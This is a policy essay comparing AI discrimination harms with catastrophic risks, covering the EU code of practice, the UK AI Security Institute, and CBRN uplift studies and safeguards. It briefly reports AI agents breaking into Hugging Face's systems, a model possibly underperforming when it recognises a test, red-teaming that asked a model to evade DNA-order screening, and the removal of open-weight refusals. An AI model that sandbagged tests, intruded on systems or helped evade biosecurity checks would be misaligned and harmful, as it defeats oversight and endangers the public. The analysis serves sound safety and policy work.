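The contrast between observed and forecast harm has also become less sharp since 2024. Autonomous cyberattacks stopped being purely hypothetical when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Mass-casualty attacks with AI-designed weapons are still forecasts, and a government can't wait to observe one before it acts. The difference between observed and forecast harm justifies using different kinds of evidence, but it doesn't by itself show which harm deserves more attention. An auditor can count the people a welfare system has already wronged,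 while someone assessing weapons risk has to rely on capability tests and scenarios.

### Models, uses and existing law

Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it helps novices with a weapons task. Discrimination is harder to test then, because the same model might rank job applicants for a bank, summarise medical notes and write advertisements. The developer usually knows nothing about the applicants, the job or the employer's past decisions. For discrimination, regulating the employer's use of the model therefore seems more sensible than regulating the developer.

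Some bias comes from the model itself. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research on African American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. An employer using such a model can't easily correct a prejudice it acquired in training, and may never discover it. Catastrophic risks also depend on how a model is used. An agent that can only draft emails is less dangerous than the same agent with access to a power company's control system. Most risks of both kinds arise partly in the model and partly in its use, so a law that regulates only the model or only its use will miss some of the causes.

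Existing remedies are also a less reliable guide than they seem. Discrimination law could address the Dutch risk scores because they depended on nationality. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory and unlawful use of nationality data, but by then the families had been in debt for years. Robodebt fell mostly outside discrimination law, because its formula was unfair to people with irregular incomes, a group that law doesn't generally protect. They needed a class action over unlawful debts to get their money back. A policy that leaves all everyday AI harm to discrimination law would therefore have missed Robodebt, one of the worst examples.

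Existing law also covers catastrophes, since murder, hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes. The main difference is how much a remedy can achieve afterwards. Australia could repay the money it had taken, though it couldn't undo the years of distress. No court can compensate the dead, and a developer sued for a disaster that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the victims' families. This is the best of the five reasons for regulating catastrophic risks in advance, and it also applies to some everyday harms that are permanent for the people concerned, such as the wrongful removal of a child.

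### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that rely on the model. The definition has no minimum number of deaths, and because it includes fundamental rights, discrimination can in principle be a systemic risk.

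The safety chapter of the code of practice covers developers of models with systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these as developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the code (Torchio and Goodger, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, 2025). The drafters changed the list of risks with each new draft. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the dates of the first three drafts.

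| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Core list |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; harmful manipulation; large-scale, illegal discrimination | Core list |
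| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional list |
| Final code, 10 July 2025 | The same four | An example that developers must consider |

The second draft of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still required developers to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, although Torchio and Goodger say it made this optional. The draft moved privacy, surveillance and illegal content to a list of additional risks for consideration. The third draft added discrimination to that list. In its introduction, the chairs described their work as mainly streamlining, clarifying and simplifying.

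As CDT reports, the drafters said that the optional risks were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT went through those laws and found gaps in each one:

- The AI Act's rules on fundamental rights mostly apply to finished AI systems. A system built on a very capable model may not count as high-risk, and then most of those rules don't apply. Only public bodies and some private ones have to assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights.
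- Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide which ones case by case.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and it requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

CDT's analysis shows that the other laws don't fully replace a test of the model. Those laws still have some use, because an employer that discriminates breaks the law whichever model it uses.

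Under the third draft, a developer had to decide in advance what level of each core risk would be unacceptable. For an optional risk, it had this duty only if it selected that risk, and outside assessors would check only the risks it had selected. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), added that developers could refuse to share information about the unselected risks with European companies building on their models.

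Some critics said that the third draft put corporate interests above human rights. Torchio and Goodger report that industry had privileged access to the Commission and that experts in the working groups saw transparency decline around the time of this draft. The lobbying may well have influenced the list, but the drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The Act covers only risks "specific to" the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker systems can discriminate too, as with Robodebt, which needed only arithmetic. CDT considers this reading too narrow, arguing that the most capable models amplify old risks because so many products depend on them, and that the Act itself treats wide reach as a source of systemic risk.

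The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is a compromise. Every signatory must assess four specified risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also list other possible risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. The code's examples include discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power. The signatory then examines the nature and sources of each of these other risks and decides whether it is systemic. If it is, the signatory must develop scenarios for it, estimate the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level, as with the four specified risks.

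A developer considering discrimination in hiring would probably find that the risk grows with the model's reach and could spread through many products. But it might conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, because older models discriminate just as much, and stop there. It can't do this with a weapons risk, because the code has already classified that risk as systemic.

Torchio and Goodger welcome the final code for no longer ranking systemic risks, but in practice it still has a two-level list. The final code is nevertheless a considerable improvement on the third draft, because developers must consider rights before dismissing them. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important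 provisions on fundamental rights. The code's fourth specified risk, manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, also differs from this account's fourth category. The code includes concentration of power only as one of the examples that developers must consider.

### The UK institute's change of name

The United Kingdom separated catastrophic risks from bias by changing the focus of its AI Safety Institute, which it set up in November 2023 to study advanced AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks.

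Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons technology committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and matched what the public expected of such a body. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The letter also mentioned dangers that models could pose without a malicious user. Kyle's department would remain responsible for addressing bias, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination.

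It is unclear how much the institute's work changed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Kyle said the work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, according to Raywood, a technology journalist. If so, the announcement mostly confirmed an existing division of work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was still "deeply concerned". He said the government had earlier promised to address a range of harms through Hogarth's institute, and it was unclear whether anyone still planned to do so.

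Birtwistle's second point is more important than his first. The institute can test frontier models in depth, and a programme that supports new ideas about fairness is no substitute for that, even if an institute of weapons and cybersecurity specialists may be a poor place to study unfair hiring. The government could have answered him by naming another body to test the same models for bias, but Kyle's letter did not name one.

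The institute's new list also includes harms that are not catastrophes, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, which criminals commit against one victim at a time and which happen every day. The UK separated crime and national security from fairness, regardless of how many people each harm affects or how suddenly it happens. That division may work for government departments, but it is no reason to think bias is less serious than fraud.

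### Whether separation diverts attention

Many critics believe that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that people suffer now. *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The same article argues that rich countries' concern with extinction can minimise future suffering while ignoring what people in poorer countries already endure.

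Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made the best-known political case against a narrow list of AI risks in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she was due at Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity. She also described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. In each case she asked whether the harm was not existential for the person or the family. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". In a briefing, a White House official gave this as one of the speech's three goals (The American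 Presidency Project, 2023).

Harris used "existential" in a different sense from the scale of crises described in the first section. A wrongful imprisonment can ruin a life without threatening a civilization, and a government that used one word for both would find it harder to plan for either. But her conclusion doesn't depend on the word. She asked governments to deal with both kinds of harm but didn't ask them to do so in the same way, so separate rules are compatible with her view if neither set is neglected.

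Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention, at least for individuals, in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would not vary between topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

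The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Capability ratings for immediate risks also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase could easily be chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, those ratings should have fallen. In every group in the third experiment, participants considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones.

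One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). The third experiment, with more people, found a small change in the opposite direction that was also consistent with no effect. The evidence against a large distraction effect is therefore fairly good, but a small one remains possible.

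The experiments are weaker evidence about governments than about individuals. Participants read a few headlines once and can rate every danger highly, but ministers have to divide a fixed budget and limited staff, and politicians hear from lobbyists and advisers for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

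The European and British cases are better evidence on this point than any survey. In both, officials reduced the place of bias in a programme on frontier AI while keeping weapons and cyberattacks. The cases show that officials can remove a harm from an agenda by referring to other laws or departments, without anybody checking that those laws or departments deal with it effectively. They do not show that total spending on fairness fell, or that the money would otherwise have gone to fairness. The experiments also weaken Kyle's use of public expectations to justify priorities, because people in both countries were at least as concerned about immediate harms as about catastrophic ones. He may still have been right about what they expect from a security agency.

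### How ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that catastrophic risks are separate from bias and unfairness. She calls the usual picture of AI catastrophe "decisive" because a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends civilization or permanently cripples it. She proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions over years until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

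Harms also accumulated in the previous section's example of 2,000 thefts, but those were similar crimes that added up. Kasirzadeh is concerned with different harms that make each other worse. For example, fake videos make people distrust official announcements, and surveillance makes them distrust the state issuing those announcements. During a blackout, the grid may recover if most households follow instructions to save power, but the blackout may last for weeks if half of them assume the instructions are a trick. No single fake video would have caused this, and assessing each one separately would have revealed little danger.

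Her main scenario is set in 2040, after manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have weakened many societies. Attackers then use AI to disable power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust prevents governments from restoring order or helping each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and recovery becomes impossible.

Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She agrees that the interactions are complex, and says governments therefore need to monitor them and look for early warnings. That is fair, but she concedes that the monitoring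 systems still need significant development. Until they exist, it is hard to say which everyday harms belong on a list of catastrophic risks.

The scenario also depends on a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which is already on most catastrophe lists, so it shows the need for resilience more clearly than it shows that unfair decisions alone can cause a catastrophe. The Dutch and Australian scandals damaged trust in government, as her theory would predict. But courts, journalists and parliaments eventually exposed both, and the countries recovered without coming close to collapse. Accumulation seems most dangerous where those institutions are already weak, or where AI is weakening them.

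Even so, her argument undermines any policy that treats everyday harms as irrelevant to catastrophic ones. She describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks leave gaps between them where risks can build up unnoticed. She proposes closing those gaps by connecting two distinct kinds of oversight rather than by putting all risks on a single list. She thinks decisive risks need central control and rapid emergency responses, somewhat like nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risks need many bodies that each watch a sector and share what they find.

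### The case for separate lists

The practical reason to separate catastrophic risks from bias is that they require different tests. To test a hiring tool for discrimination, an auditor might compare its recommendations for 100 men and 100 women. If it recommends 30 of the men and 18 of the women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% that US regulators adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The auditor then has to find out whether the requirements of the job justify the difference. A test of how much an AI system helps someone build a weapon needs no information about applicants or employers, and neither test measures the other danger.

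The tests also require different expertise. Under the European code, evaluators should combine technical skill with expertise in the particular risk, such as a relevant doctorate or three years of experience in the field. A virologist qualified to evaluate biological weapons risks would be of little use in a study of hiring. The tests also differ in how openly they can be conducted. The UK institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on the dual-use scientific abilities of AI, and publishing all the details of that work could help an attacker. An audit for discrimination benefits from publicity, because people whom a system has wronged often know things about it that the auditor doesn't.

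A single agency could employ specialists in both catastrophic risk and fairness. But whenever its leaders set a budget, they would have to choose between a possible disaster and a long queue of actual complaints, and either could crowd out the other. With separate teams and budgets, leaders can't pull staff from fairness work to respond to a cyberattack or from weapons work to clear a backlog of appeals. This separation protects everyday fairness only if the fairness team exists and has access to the models it needs to test. The drafters' argument that other laws could deal with discrimination depends on the same condition.

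Separate bodies also have to share what they learn. From March 2017, members of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that Robodebt's averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most others with the same kind of debt never heard of the rulings. If the tribunal had been required to send such rulings to a body that looked for patterns across cases, the scheme might have ended more than two years earlier.

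## Help with making weapons of mass destruction

CBRN weapons, unlike discrimination, stayed on the European code's core list in every draft. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes this risk as misuse of a capable model with a direct path to harm. Its example of a catastrophe is several million deaths. This is far above California's threshold, so an attack can be catastrophic under California law but fall well short of what some researchers mean by the word.

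The older phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covers much the same four types of weapon, but it suits some better than others because they differ greatly in how many people they can kill and in what stops a would-be attacker.

### What limits an attacker

The general principles of a nuclear bomb have been public for decades. The hard part is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply. Making either material takes industrial plants that only states have built, and inspectors and intelligence agencies watch for such plants. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, so theft is conceivable, but such a weapon would probably kill few people directly. It would mainly contaminate part of a city, which might meet a $1 billion damage threshold but not a casualty threshold.

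Making chemical weapons takes more knowledge and skill than using a stolen radioactive source, and a treaty and export controls restrict many of the ingredients. The number of victims depends on how much an attacker can make and deliver. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained chemists, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack was terrible, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands, but the toll was small for an organisation with that much money and staff.

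Biological weapons are different because pathogens reproduce. An attacker needs little material to start with, and a contagious disease could spread far beyond the place of release. Controls on materials also work less well because weapons work and ordinary research use much of the same equipment and supplies, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The public's main protection has been the difficulty of the work, which takes both specialised knowledge and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn in a lab from someone who already has it. Aum Shinrikyo also tried biological weapons and failed.

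Policymakers worry most about biological weapons, because they could at worst do far more harm than chemical or radiological ones, and because a language model might supply the expertise that is the main obstacle to making them. In October 2026 the UK Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for work on biological threats. Eleven days earlier Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, had warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Developers have similar priorities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its latest flagship models, has a chapter on biological and chemical capabilities but none on nuclear or radiological ones.

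### Three legal wordings

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) covers a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The European code covers risks from enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the damage they could do. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) is narrower, recognising a severe risk if a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons.

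| Text | Weapons | Who might use them | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | All four types | Anyone, apart from lawful federal activity | "Expert-level" |
| European code | All four types | Anyone, including people who cause accidents | A significant change in barriers or impact |
| Seoul statement | Chemical and biological | Non-state actors | "Meaningful" |

"Expert-level" is the most awkward of these terms, because SB 53 doesn't define it. It could mean that the model's answers are as good as an expert's, or that the model enables its user to perform like an expert. Many current models would meet the first standard on at least some questions, but hardly any novice in a published laboratory study has met the second. Under either reading, the term excludes mediocre help that still makes a difference. A model with the knowledge of a good undergraduate might save an attempt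 that would otherwise have failed in its first week, and a developer could argue that this help was not expert-level. The Seoul wording would cover such help. It also includes acquiring weapons and their means of delivery, whereas SB 53 mentions only creation and release.

The Seoul statement leaves out states. Ministers had some reason to do this, since the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the statement reaffirms, already bind most governments. A state programme also employs specialists, so a chatbot helps it less in relative terms. But Chan and colleagues argue that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for a state with expert staff, secret data and automated laboratories. California's law does cover foreign governments, because it exempts only the lawful activity of the US federal government.

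Leaving out nuclear weapons is easier to defend, because building them depends so much on obtaining fissile material. The omission would matter more if AI systems began helping weak states with the engineering or helping smugglers deceive export officials.

Published information is a harder problem because SB 53 excludes it only if it is available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". If one page of a university textbook answers the question, the exclusion clearly applies. It may not apply if a model gathers facts scattered across 40 papers that partly contradict each other, works out which are right and adapts the result to the user's equipment. Every fact is public, but nobody has published that answer, so a court could reasonably decide that it was not available in a substantially similar form. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't protect a developer whose AI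 agent orders supplies or operates laboratory machines for an attacker.

The other two texts have no such exclusion and hardly need one, because help that someone could get equally well from any library is neither meaningful nor significant.

### What uplift compares

The size of a model's uplift depends on what researchers compare the model with. Larkfield, the hypothetical company in the first section, compared its model with ordinary tools. A developer could also compare a new model with models that people can already use. This comparison measures marginal risk, the extra danger from releasing the new model given everything already available.

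Marginal risk is the natural measure for a company deciding on one release, but it can hide a cumulative increase. If each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous model, no single release looks alarming, but by the tenth the chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Regulators therefore also need a fixed comparison, such as the internet without AI. This comparison is getting harder to make because search engines now put AI answers at the top of their results, and researchers have to block them.

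Uplift depends just as much on who the user is. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Experts mainly gain speed and breadth. Organised groups can pool skills, and insiders can get around the checks that a laboratory relies on. A single figure can't represent the uplift for all these groups, so the review recommends reporting results separately for each one.

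### How a small rise in success changes expected harm

The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula from national security in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. In a simplified version, if ten amateur groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average, the expected toll is 10 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 100 deaths a year. Raising each group's chance of success to 0.2% would add another 100 expected deaths a year.

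A model that raises the chance of success to 0.2% doubles the expected toll to 200 deaths a year, even though 998 of every 1,000 attempts still fail. If the model also leads five more groups a year to try, by making the project look feasible, the expected toll rises to 300 (15 attempts × 0.002 × 10,000 deaths).

No trial could realistically detect that change in the success rate, because an 80% chance of telling 0.1% from 0.2% would require about 23,500 people in each group. Researchers have to study easier tasks, at which more people succeed, and then judge how far the results apply to the harder ones.

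Novices may not be the main concern. Suppose a skilled team makes one attempt every ten years, with a 20% chance of killing 100,000 people. Its expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year. A model that raises the team's chance to 22% adds 200 deaths a year, twice as many as it would add by doubling the novices' success rate. These inputs are invented, and the true ones could be a hundred times higher or lower. But the example shows that a reassuringly small test result for one kind of user is a poor guide to total risk.

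### Early studies and the Virology Capabilities Test

The public debate began in 2023 with a classroom exercise at MIT. Within an hour, students had used chatbots to identify potential pandemic pathogens and get suggestions for how someone might acquire them. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the students would have done as well with a search engine.

Two early studies compared people working with and without a language model. RAND, an American research organisation, had teams plan biological attacks and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI gave 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, questions about stages of making a biological threat. Chan and colleagues report that access to GPT-4 gave at most a mild and non-significant improvement in accuracy over the internet alone. Both studies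 are now dated because they tested models several generations behind today's. They also assessed only plans and answers, so they couldn't show what anyone would manage in a laboratory.

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measured the models' own expertise. It asks about practical problems in virology experiments, and a model must pick out every correct statement from a list, so one mistake fails the whole question. Virologists answering within their own specialities, who could use any resources except language models and colleagues, scored 22.1%, while the best model at the time scored 43.8%. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in November 2026 with some of its safeguards off. That figure leaves out questions the model refused, so it measures what the model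 knows, and an ordinary user would get less from it.

Outscoring virologists on a test doesn't establish that a model provides uplift, because the test doesn't measure how well people perform with the model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without language models. Another 47 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers assigned each of them to one condition. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four task sets where comparison was possible.

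The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' help. Also, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on practical skill comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models, with the models' safety filters off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus. Nobody taught them how, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

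The main measure was whether people completed a sequence of three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The models did help with parts of the work. People who had them were more likely to succeed at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and did so about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

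The trial was too small to prove that chatbots can't help a bioterrorist, though some readers took it that way. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Even a modest 1.4-fold improvement, if it carried over to real attacks, would raise the expected toll in the example above from 100 deaths a year to 140. On the other hand, an attacker would face obstacles that the participants didn't, such as finding a fully equipped laboratory and combining the steps into a complete project.

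*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, changes the explanation for the result. It draws on participants' notebooks and conversations for one task. The original coding suggested that 56 people with models had chosen the right materials and that only 12 of them (about 21%) then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%.

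Part of the failure therefore came from the models' bad advice on a step that needed no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, which is plausible but untested.

According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the evidence as of July 2026 shows large uplift for finding information, substantial uplift for design, and low and uncertain uplift for the whole process from idea to weapon. The paper adds that in future trials, a model that recognises it is being tested may perform worse than it would for a real user.

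### Developers' ratings and safeguards

Companies have tightened safeguards without waiting for a decisive trial. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because small trials had shown that it notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which activated extra safeguards, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Under the framework OpenAI had adopted that spring, "High" meant that a model could meaningfully help a person with basic training create a known threat. The next level, "Critical", included helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat.

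GPT-6.2 Astra is still rated High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports, although its cybersecurity rating is Critical. Some of OpenAI's newer tests cover skills that would matter more to an expert than to a novice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that uses 21 unpublished experimental results to test whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI calls this test exploratory, and it does not directly measure help with making a weapon.

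Developers use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen conversations and block some of them. They may also give verified scientists access to abilities that other users don't get. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, lists "trust-based access" among the model's safeguards.

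Before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, SecureBio found a weakness in one of these layers by asking the model for help getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas previous models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every one. Versions with the full public safeguards had always blocked all the requests, so ordinary users were probably never exposed to the weakness. But the early version might rarely have refused someone who had tricked the classifiers or whom OpenAI trusted enough to exempt from them.

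SB 53 doesn't require an outside test like SecureBio's. A large developer only has to say how it uses third parties and how much they were involved.

### A textbook tutor, a design tool and an open-weight model

A model that explains how viruses enter cells at an undergraduate level does not pose a catastrophic risk under any of the three wordings. California's exclusion for public information applies directly. Blocking such answers would inconvenience many students and do little to stop an attacker, who could find the same information in a textbook. Some tests of safeguards therefore penalise excessive caution as well as excessive help. The *BioTIER* benchmark (2026), for example, checks whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and answers harmless ones.

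The case becomes harder if the same user returns every day for two months with photographs of failed experiments. Each answer might resemble something in a manual, but together they correct the user's own mistakes, which is close to supplying the tacit knowledge whose scarcity has protected the public so far. A developer that judges each question separately would miss this, so its safeguards have to cover the pattern of a user's requests.

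Biological design tools are AI models trained on proteins or DNA that propose new molecules or sequences for medicine and research. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, produce general output and adapt to many different tasks. A tool that only designs proteins does not meet that definition, and it would normally use far less computation than the law's threshold. The European code also covers only general-purpose models.

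Yet some of these tools could be dangerous. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The developers of one DNA model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it further. No published study has yet shown a working new human pathogen designed by AI.

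Restricting access to design tools may not be enough, because a general-purpose agent might rebuild one. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test of this ability that the UK institute built with SecureBio. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards matched or exceeded the published results on some tasks. If an attacker used a frontier model to rebuild a design tool, SB 53 might still apply, because the model would have contributed to the weapon through that tool. Legislators who want to cover design tools directly would need a definition based on what a tool can do with dangerous organisms, because definitions based on computation or generality would miss these tools.

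Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Users can then remove its refusals and bypass the classifiers on the developer's servers, and the developer can't recall the copies. The decision to release is therefore almost the only safeguard. Reflection, an open-weight developer, based that decision partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether its Beam model gave novices more help in planning a biological weapon than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The results were not statistically significant, and Reflection treats them as one piece of evidence among several. They can't show that the two models are equally safe, because a trial this small would probably miss a real difference.

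California's exclusion for public information doesn't cover a rival model's answers. But a developer could argue that its own model made no material contribution, because the attacker could have used the rival model instead. If courts accepted that argument, every developer could use it, and none would be responsible for help that all of them provided.

Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap may differ for biology, but if it is similar, a company that withholds a dangerous biological ability delays public access to it by months, and governments have to use that time to strengthen other defences.

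### Whether knowledge is the bottleneck

Sceptics argue that the attention to models is misplaced. They say that information about pathogens was available long before chatbots, and that attackers fail because they lack materials, equipment and practical skills. The laboratory trial and Aum Shinrikyo's record seem to support them. In the UK institute's tests, which also partly fit this view, models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

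The objection is partly right, because a difficult practical stage keeps success rare, but better knowledge can still raise the risk. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an amateur has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four and a 1% chance of completing the last, which depends on manual skill. The chance of completing all five is about 1 in 1,600. A model that raises the chance to 90% for each of the first four stages, but doesn't help with the last, raises the overall chance to about 1 in 150, more than ten times higher. The model would make no difference only if the last stage were impossible for the attacker.

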